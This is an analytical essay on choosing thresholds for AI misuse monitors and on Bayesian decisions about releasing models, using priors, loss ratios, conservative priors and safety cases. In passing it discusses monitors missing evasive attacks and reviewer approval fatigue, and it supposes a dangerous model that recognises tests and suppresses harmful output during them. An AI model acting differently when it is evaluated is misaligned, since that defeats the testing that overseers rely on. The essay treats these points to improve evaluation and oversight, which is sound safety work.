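*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by AI models, and assumes that 8 percent of cases are unethical. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25 percent of unethical cases and at least 70 percent of its alerts are correct. No monitor met this standard. A monitor that caught exactly 75 percent of unethical cases would meet it only if it flagged at most 2.8 percent of ethical ones. If only one case in 10,000 were unethical, that limit would fall to about 0.003 percent.

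A standard of 70 percent is far too strict for some uses and too lenient for others. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that the acceptable share of false alerts depends on what happens after an alert. More false alerts can be acceptable when each one prompts a callback before a large bank transfer than when each one blocks a routine call. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, which raises the base rate among the items checked.

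### How the cost of an alert depends on the action

The table below applies the cost rule to the example detector for four possible actions. It assumes that one item in 10,000 is harmful, that a miss costs $10,000 and that every action fully prevents the harm. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

| Action after an alert | Cost of a false alarm | Score threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
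| Fallback to a weaker model | $0.50 | 0.65 | 26% | 9% |
| Human review | $2 | 1.35 | 9% | 26% |
| Refusal | $5 | 1.80 | 4% | 42% |
| Shutting down an agent's job | $200 | 3.65 | 0.01% | 95% |

The same detector can therefore be useful for choosing which requests go to a weaker model and nearly useless for deciding when to shut down an agent. The action an alert triggers also affects C_miss. If the fallback model still gives half of the harmful help, an alert prevents only half of the harm, and the likelihood ratio has to be twice as high to justify the action. A human review after the user has received the answer may prevent none of the harm from that answer.

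Some guards for AI agents can respond to a step in more than one way. *DreamGuard* (2026) holds an agent's step at one threshold and blocks it at another, with a stricter limit on false alerts for blocking. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) chooses whether to carry out a step, ask the user or refuse. The operator adjusts a threshold by hand to suit their own tolerance for risk.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how many there are. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), which monitors AI agents that do security testing, a false alarm only sends a legitimate step to a human for approval. But many false alarms risk "approval fatigue", in which reviewers stop paying attention and approve whatever they see. At that point, each extra false alarm makes misses more likely. Refusing to act may also leave a real emergency unanswered, so *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public-safety work, gives each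 scenario its own pair of costs.

The choice of baseline that Elkan warns about can change which threshold is best. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) flags bets for which an AI system's probability estimates contradict one another, and counts the worst quarter of bets as harmful. It recommends a threshold of about 0.15 when correcting a bet costs little and about 0.22 when escalating it costs a lot. The higher threshold reduces the share of harmful bets caught from 91 to 51 percent, and the false-alarm rate from 3.1 to 1.5 percent. Per 1,000 bets, it misses 100 more harmful bets and raises 12 fewer false alarms. If escalation has a cost only when the alarm is false, the higher threshold is better only when a false alarm costs more than eight times as much as a missed harmful bet. If every escalation costs the same, the higher threshold avoids 112 escalations, so it is better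 once an escalation costs about 90 percent as much as a missed harmful bet.

### Studies that weigh the errors

Google DeepMind used weights to set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimised

50 × (false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic) + 5 × (miss rate on attacks)

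The formula gives the false-alarm rate much more weight than the miss rate, but a single miss can still count for more than a single false alarm because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. The formula corresponds to a likelihood-ratio threshold of 10, so if one request in 10,000 were an attack, a miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

An earlier version weighted misses by 1 instead of 5, which makes one miss count as much as about 200 false alarms at the same base rate. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because the miss rates were extremely high. For the probe they selected, the change raised false alarms on ordinary traffic from 0.21 to 0.7 percent and lowered misses on short attack prompts from 16.7 to 8.6 percent. With one attack in 10,000 requests, that exchange is worthwhile if one miss is worse than about 600 false alarms. On attacks rewritten to evade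 detection, misses fell from 70 to 42 percent.

Kramár and colleagues also tried hard cutoffs for the false-alarm rate, which would have been closer to Neyman's rule, but found the resulting metric "too confusing" because it changes abruptly at the cutoff. They set their own weights by judgement rather than measurement. When comparing probes, for instance, they give false alarms a weight of 50 on ordinary traffic but only 2 on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of the short questions of this kind.

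*The More the Better?* (2026) compares a single language model with a team of models at finding defects in financial memos, and calculates how much a miss must cost, relative to a false alarm, for the team to be the better choice. The team caught more defects but raised more false alarms. At the share of defects in these memos, the team has the lower total cost once a miss costs as much as 0.4 to 1.3 false alarms, depending on the model. If only 1 to 5 percent of the checked items had defects, this break-even point would be roughly 10 to 60 times higher. The study also tried other setups at a defect share of 2 percent. Taking the majority verdict of three runs had the lowest cost as long as a miss cost less than roughly 15 to 55 false alarms. The team did not have the lowest cost at any ratio tried, up to 200. Readers who don't know exactly what a miss costs can still use these results if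 they know whether it is above or below the break-even point.

### The Lindley-Savage argument

The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage argued that a consistent tester must always weigh the two error rates in this way. Suppose a tester considers two tests equally good, one with 1 percent false alarms and 60 percent misses, and another with 5 percent false alarms and 40 percent misses. The tester could toss a coin to choose between them, giving 3 percent false alarms and 50 percent misses on average. Because the tester is happy with either test, the coin toss must be just as good. The same holds for a biased coin, so on a graph of misses against false alarms, every point on the straight line between the two tests is equally good.

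Mixing each test with some third test in the same way shows that all such lines must be parallel. The tester therefore has a constant rate of exchange between the two errors, here five percentage points of misses for one of false alarms, and should choose the test that minimises

a × (false-alarm rate) + b × (miss rate)

where a and b are constants. In the cost rule, a is (1 − π) × C_FA and b is π × C_miss. The argument doesn't require the tester to know these costs or the base rate, only to have consistent preferences between tests.

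A tester who uses an alpha of 1 percent everywhere does not trade false alarms against misses at a constant rate. Suppose the example detector scores half of the items once and the other half nine times, with independent errors, and averages the nine scores. For the second half, an alpha of 1 percent under a safe null gives a threshold of 0.775. But an average of 0.775 is 57 times as probable from a safe item as from an unsafe one, so the tester flags some items whose scores are evidence that they are safe. *Justify Your Alpha*, a guide for psychologists, calls this effect Lindley's paradox and gives it as a reason not to use 5 percent by default. Across both halves, the tester flags 1 percent of safe items and misses 31 percent of unsafe ones. A single likelihood-ratio threshold of 8.4 for both halves would keep false alarms at 1 percent and reduce misses to 26 percent.

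The statistician John Pratt pointed out that the argument uses only error rates, which Neyman and Pearson also used to judge tests. He did so in *Decisions as statistical evidence and Birnbaum's confidence concept*, a reply to Allan Birnbaum written decades before it appeared online in 2016. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) credited the Neyman-Pearson school with recognising that the choice between tests is partly subjective. But he thought that careful study of admissible tests, those that no other test improves on, leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities.

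Birnbaum objected that the argument concerns decisions, while scientists mostly use tests to report evidence. This objection hardly applies to refusal classifiers, because blocking a request is a decision.

### The case for a fixed limit

A defender of Neyman's approach can accept the coin-toss argument and still object that nobody can agree on a and b. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, notes that some consequences of medical tests, such as anxiety and pain, "resist precise cost quantification". Doctors therefore fix the accuracy for one group of patients and maximize it for the other. Setting a and b is even harder for AI systems, because false alarms and misses often harm different people.

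An outsider can also audit a fixed limit. If a developer promises to refuse at most 0.5 percent of harmless requests, an auditor can collect a new sample of harmless requests and count the refusals. To audit a cost-based threshold, the auditor would have to accept the developer's estimate of the base rate and its judgment of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example with one harmful item in 10,000, a developer could defend any threshold from −0.33, where one miss counts as much as 142,000 false alarms, to 2.33, where it counts as much as 700, and no experiment could prove that judgment wrong. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, adds that weighing errors by cost gives no explicit guarantee about the rate of either error.

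The audit needs new data because, as Huang confirms, a classifier tuned to meet a limit on its training data will on average fail to meet it on later cases.

Several recent studies of AI monitors set a fixed limit on one type of error. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits the share of attacks that get through, then lets through as many harmless requests as possible within that limit. This corresponds to treating "unsafe" as the null hypothesis. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, instead limit false alarms to 10 percent, reasoning that an operator has a fixed budget for dealing with them. That limit would still allow 100,000 false alarms per million harmless interactions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes both approaches and uses a false-alarm limit, but does not measure the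 cost of false reviews and blocks.

The example with one and nine scores is a weaker argument against fixed limits than it seems, because the tester did badly as a result of applying the 1 percent limit to each half separately. If the limit applies only to the overall false-alarm rate, the best way to meet it is the single likelihood-ratio threshold of 8.4. However, protecting small groups, such as the chemists whose questions Anthropic's classifiers refused, requires separate limits, which usually cause some more misses.

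### When the base rate changes

Both methods lead to likelihood-ratio tests, so at any base rate there is a one-to-one match between alphas and weightings of misses against false alarms. The methods respond differently when the base rate changes. The table compares a fixed alpha of 1 percent under a safe null with a fixed weighting that counts one miss as equal to 700 false alarms. The fixed-alpha test has a threshold of 2.33 at every base rate, with 1 percent false alarms and 63 percent misses.

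| Base rate | Price implied by the fixed alpha | Threshold at a fixed price of 700 | False alarms at that threshold | Misses at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7,000 | 3.48 | 0.03% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 700 | 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 1.18 | 12% | 21% |

If harmful requests become ten times as common, an operator who follows the cost rule lowers the threshold and catches most of them. An operator with a fixed alpha keeps the old threshold and still misses 63 percent, which amounts to treating each miss as a tenth as serious as before. If a miss costs 700 times as much as a false alarm, keeping the old threshold makes the total cost of errors about 70 percent higher than it would be under the cost rule.

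But the operator may be wrong about the base rate. If it believes that one request in 1,000 is harmful when the true figure is still one in 10,000, it will lower the threshold unnecessarily, and its errors will cost about 2.5 times as much as at the old threshold. False alerts will also rise from about 10,000 to 119,000 per million requests, which could overwhelm human reviewers. A fixed alpha keeps that workload stable without requiring an estimate of the base rate.

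An operator who does trust the new estimate can apply it without retraining the detector. Elkan proves a formula that amounts to multiplying the detector's odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a request a 99 percent probability of being harmful. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful, the correct probability is only about 1 percent. An operator who counts a missed harmful request as 700 times as bad as a false alarm should still flag it, because the threshold for flagging is then 0.14 percent.

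The formula assumes that only the mix of requests has changed and that harmful requests still get the same range of scores. If the base rate rose because users were sharing a new way around the classifier, the operator would need new examples as well as a new threshold.

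## Bayesian decisions about releasing a model

The cost rule needs a base rate, which the operator of an AI service can estimate by checking a sample of its traffic. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has nothing to sample, because the decision happens once and no earlier model is quite like this one. The developer can instead use a prior probability, a number for how strongly someone believes the model is dangerous before seeing the test results.

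A Bayesian decision-maker starts from this prior probability, updates it with the results, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) uses the same method to decide whether an organisation should launch a new policy or roll it back.

### The evidence needed for release

Let O₀ be the prior odds of danger, the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. A 50 percent probability of danger gives odds of 1, and a 10 percent probability gives odds of 1/9. The developer updates the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the test result.

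Releasing a dangerous model is a miss, and holding back a safe one is a false alarm. Let L be the cost of the miss divided by the cost of the false alarm. Releasing is no worse than holding back when

P(dangerous) × L ≤ P(safe)

which means that the updated odds are at most 1/L. The test result must therefore satisfy

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O₀)

Kaur derives this rule and applies it to a regulator who considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If the regulator starts from even odds that the model is safe, they should approve release only when the result is at least 100 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

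Suppose a dangerous model produces harm in 1 percent of trials and a safe one in 0.5 percent. Each trial without harm then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so it takes 915 such trials to reduce those odds a hundredfold. If the dangerous model's rate is 0.1 percent and the safe model's is still half that, it takes 9,204 trials, and at 0.01 percent it takes 92,097.

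The table gives the number of clean trials needed at a dangerous rate of 1 percent for other priors and loss ratios.

| Prior probability of danger | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 460 | 917 |
| 10% | 478 | 936 | 1,393 |
| 50% | 915 | 1,372 | 1,829 |
| 90% | 1,351 | 1,808 | 2,265 |

Making a wrongful release ten times as bad adds only about 457 trials, because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of L, while making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number of trials by ten.

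The number of clean trials required also depends on the harm rate assumed for a safe model. It would fall from 915 to 459 if a safe model were assumed never to produce harm. A model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent would complete 915 trials without harm only about 1 percent of the time, so a developer who expects that rate should plan for some harmful outputs. Each harmful output doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, and offsetting it takes about 138 clean trials. On average, a model with a 0.5 percent harm rate would reach the regulator's threshold after about 3,000 trials.

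### Common and rare harms

By Mayo's rule, a clean result is strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have produced some harm in the test. In 520 trials, a model with a harm rate of 1 percent would almost certainly produce at least one harm, but a model with a rate of 0.01 percent would be unlikely to. The table shows how the result of a 520-prompt test changes the odds that a model is dangerous, using Kaur's assumption that a safe model's harm rate is half that of a dangerous one.

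| Dangerous rate | Effect of a clean result | Effect of one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Odds divided by 13.7 | Odds divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | Odds divided by 3.7 | Odds divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | Odds divided by 1.3 | Odds multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Odds divided by 1.03 | Odds multiplied by 1.9 |

For common harms, a clean result is therefore stronger evidence than a single harmful output. The two are equally strong at a dangerous rate of about 0.13 percent, and below that rate the harmful output is stronger. Kaur uses this to argue, against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, that the benchmarks can support claims about common harms.

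A more discriminating test can achieve much more than a longer one. Kaur's more discriminating campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. Achieving the same reduction would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a dangerous rate of 0.1 percent. Three failed campaigns divide the odds by 729, more than the regulator requires. If the campaign also succeeded against 90 percent of safe models, no number of failures would change the odds. A reported attack success rate is therefore uninformative without the corresponding rate for safe models.

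### Testing further

Before choosing between release and delay, the developer can run more tests. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), which concerns when to stop searching a collection of documents, explains how to limit the cost using the expected value of perfect information. This is how much the outcome would improve, on average, if the truth were known before the decision. Further tests that cost more than this are not worth running.

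Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, delaying a safe model costs $10 million, and releasing an unsafe one costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $5 million if the model is held back and $500 million if it is released. Perfect information about whether the model is safe would eliminate the $5 million expected loss, so no test is worth more than that.

A single campaign of the more discriminating kind would not change the developer's decision. Even if it fails, the odds fall only to 1/9, still above the 1/100 needed for release, so the developer would hold the model back whatever the result. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) states that a test has no value for a decision if the same action remains best after every possible result. It adds that evaluating tests one at a time can undervalue tests that are useful only together. Two failed campaigns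 would reduce the odds to 1/81, still not enough, but three would justify release.

If the developer runs three campaigns and releases the model only if all of them fail, a safe model passes 72.9 percent of the time and a dangerous one 0.1 percent of the time. The expected loss falls from $5 million to about $1.9 million, so the three campaigns are worth running if they cost less than $3.1 million in total, including the cost of delay. Running five campaigns and releasing the model if at most one succeeds would be worth about $4.4 million.

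By the same calculation, a fixed plan of 915 trials that allows no harmful outputs has almost no value, because even if the model passed, releasing it and holding it back would have nearly equal expected losses.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives a rule for AI agents that can act on stored information, abstain, or check it first. The agent should check if the cost of checking plus the expected loss afterwards is less than the loss from the best immediate choice. The paper also limits the probability of a large loss, so a low average loss isn't enough to justify acting.

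Other stopping rules do not weigh losses. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation once its Bayesian estimate of the model's score is precise enough. In nine validation runs, it would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the planned trials. By default, the software requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, because rare successes matter most for dangerous capabilities. None of the nine runs had a success rate that low, although Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. A precise estimate may still not settle the decision, since an interval one percentage point wide can include both 0.1 and 0.9 percent.

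The developer may also have overlooked some kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a failure unlike any seen so far. The bound is a confidence sequence, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it falls below a chosen limit. The method needs no prior, but the developer still has to choose the limit and decide which failures count, and both choices depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

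### Objections to choosing a prior

The most common objection is that nobody knows the prior probability for an unprecedented model. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity, and estimates vary from person to person. People also estimate the odds of different events. Some mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

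Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These figures cover all AI systems over several years, so they are not a prior for any single model.

The choice of prior matters because the developer may profit from release. With a loss ratio of 100, a developer who puts the prior probability of danger at 1 percent needs two clean trials, and one who puts it slightly lower needs none. A critic who puts it at 90 percent would require 1,351.

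Another objection, that catastrophic losses dominate the calculation, is weaker than it seems if the tests work as assumed. Even with a loss ratio of one million, a regulator starting from even odds would need only 2,743 clean trials to approve release if the dangerous failure rate is 1 percent.

The tests may not work as assumed. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and produce no harmful output during it. Suppose also that a dangerous model otherwise produces harmful output in 1 percent of trials, and a safe model in 0.5 percent. Then no number of clean trials can divide the odds of danger by more than about five. A run of 915 clean trials is almost no evidence, because a safe model and a dangerous one each have about a 1 percent chance of producing it.

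More tests of the same kind cannot solve this problem, and Kaur argues that different kinds may not either. If a model follows a single strategy whenever it recognises a test, that strategy limits how much can be learned from all the tests together. When the possible loss is enormous, the decision whether to release the model may therefore depend on the probability that the tests are misleading, which is small and poorly known.

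### Conservative priors

One reply is to use a set of priors instead of a single one. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify. They then consider every prior that fits those beliefs and report the least favourable result.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. Suppose a company designs a car to have a fatal accident rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are. The company needs 69 million miles without a death if it is already 90 percent confident that it has met its design goal, and 476 million if it is only 10 percent confident. A classical test, which ignores such beliefs, requires 275 million.

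The least favourable prior puts all the probability that the goal was met on the goal rate itself, and all the remaining probability just above the limit for an acceptable rate. These two rates are the hardest to tell apart, and the calculation has the same form as Kaur's. Kaur's figure of 915 trials therefore applies to more than two specific harm rates. Anyone who starts out at least 50 percent confident that the rate is 0.5 percent or lower should, after 915 clean trials, be at most about 1 percent confident that it is above 1 percent, however they spread the rest of their belief.

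The method can require much more testing than a standard prior does. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants 99 percent confidence that a program will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. If every failure rate is equally probable beforehand, 4,602 successes in a row are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate, the worst case requires 46,861. For some choices of ranges, no number of successes after a single failure is enough.

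Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one measure of reliability may be too optimistic for another. For AI models, a prior that is conservative about whether the harm rate exceeds 1 percent may not be conservative about the expected number of harmful outputs. The basic method assumes independent trials, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to correlated ones.

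Evidence from an earlier version helps less than one might expect. Suppose the company updates the self-driving car after its 69 million clean miles. If the company is 99 percent confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it still needs about 19 million clean miles with the new version, and about 170 million if it is only 80 percent confident. An AI developer who argues that a new model is safe because it resembles earlier ones faces the same problem.

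### Minimax rules and sensitivity analyses

If the set of priors included certainty that the model is dangerous, no test result could justify release. A minimax rule avoids this by comparing whole testing plans in advance and choosing the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This requires specifying the losses but not a prior.

Suppose the developer runs three of the campaigns described earlier. Holding the model back regardless of the results costs $10 million if the model is safe. Releasing it only if all three campaigns fail has an expected loss of $2.7 million if the model is safe and $1 million if it is dangerous. Releasing it if at most one campaign succeeds has an expected loss of $28 million if the model is dangerous. Releasing only if all three fail is the minimax choice among these plans because its worst-case expected loss, $2.7 million, is the smallest.

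The statistician Bruno de Finetti called the minimax rule "quite untenable". Neyman replied that he and Pearson had never promoted it as a general principle. They had devised it for cases where errors cost money and someone wants to minimise the largest possible loss. Its weakness for release decisions is that it ignores how likely a model is to be dangerous. If errors led to the same losses for a small chatbot as for a frontier model, the rule would require the same evidence for both, even though the chatbot is much less likely to be dangerous.

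A developer can also publish a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the decision changes with the assumptions. After a clean 520-prompt test with the dangerous rate set at 1 percent, someone with a loss ratio of 100 can justify release if their prior probability of danger is below about 12 percent. With a loss ratio of 1,000, the limit is about 1.4 percent. Readers can compare these limits with their own beliefs, so the developer doesn't have to defend a particular prior.

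*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a game between a defender and an attacker. It adds the option of releasing a model to defenders first, and tests the decision with 150 random draws of the uncertain inputs for each new model. Early release to defenders was best in 80 to 95 percent of draws, with the highest share for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. The draws vary the game's inputs but not its structure, so the percentages are of little use to a reader who doubts that structure.

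### Probabilities in safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to put numbers on their confidence in one such argument, that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, though the attempt helped improve the argument. They also proposed having language models act as a panel of experts who estimate the probability of each basic claim. This could make the estimates easier to reproduce but would not make them accurate.

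Anthropic has stated its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". The sabotage argument in the company's February 2026 report begins with a claim about "prior expectations", which serves as a prior but isn't a number.

Verbal ratings are hard to combine. If "unlikely" can mean anything from 5 to 30 percent, a catastrophe that requires three independent unlikely events has a probability between 0.01 and 2.7 percent. With a loss ratio of 100, release would be justified at the bottom of that range but not at the top.

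When a risk rating is verbal, readers also cannot tell how far new evidence changed it. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is Bayesian updating without numbers. The evidence is useful because it comes from real use, but a few weeks without a major incident cannot rule out a rare disaster.

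METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also covers the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for risks from automated R&D. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with those filters off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this discovery led the company to revise its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons. That rating had assumed safeguards that were partly missing, so its main error was in the assumptions rather than the test results.

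### A sceptical prior and the unsafe null

Combining a high prior probability of danger with a large loss ratio has much the same effect as taking "the model is unsafe" as the null hypothesis. In both cases, an inconclusive result does not justify release.

A Bayesian rule with a sceptical prior can be stricter than a test whose null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe. If the danger threshold is a harm rate of 1 percent and alpha is 5 percent, 299 trials without harm are enough to reject that null. But if a safe model has a harm rate of 0.5 percent, those trials divide the odds of danger by only 4.5. A regulator who considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and who releases the model on this evidence, is acting as if the prior probability of danger were at most about 4 percent.

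Running more trials after a disappointing result raises the Type I error rate of a fixed test. A Bayesian developer instead multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by the likelihood ratio of the new results, and the updated odds do not depend on why testing continued. If the two harm rates are correct, a dangerous model has at most a 1 percent chance of ever producing results that divide those odds by 100, however often the developer checks the results.

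A prior can also include evidence that isn't used in a test of the unsafe null, such as the model's design or the record of similar models. This is why the self-driving car with strong prior evidence needed only a quarter of the miles the classical test required. But the Bayesian conclusion is only as reliable as that evidence. The classical test's limit on Type I errors doesn't depend on anyone's prior, although it requires independent trials and a test that can detect the danger.

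The two approaches differ most when no useful test exists. The model then stays unreleased under an unsafe null, but the Bayesian rule lets a developer release it untested if the developer's prior odds are below 1/L. A regulator that wants to use the Bayesian rule should therefore set the prior odds and the loss ratio before the developer reports any results, just as it would set alpha.
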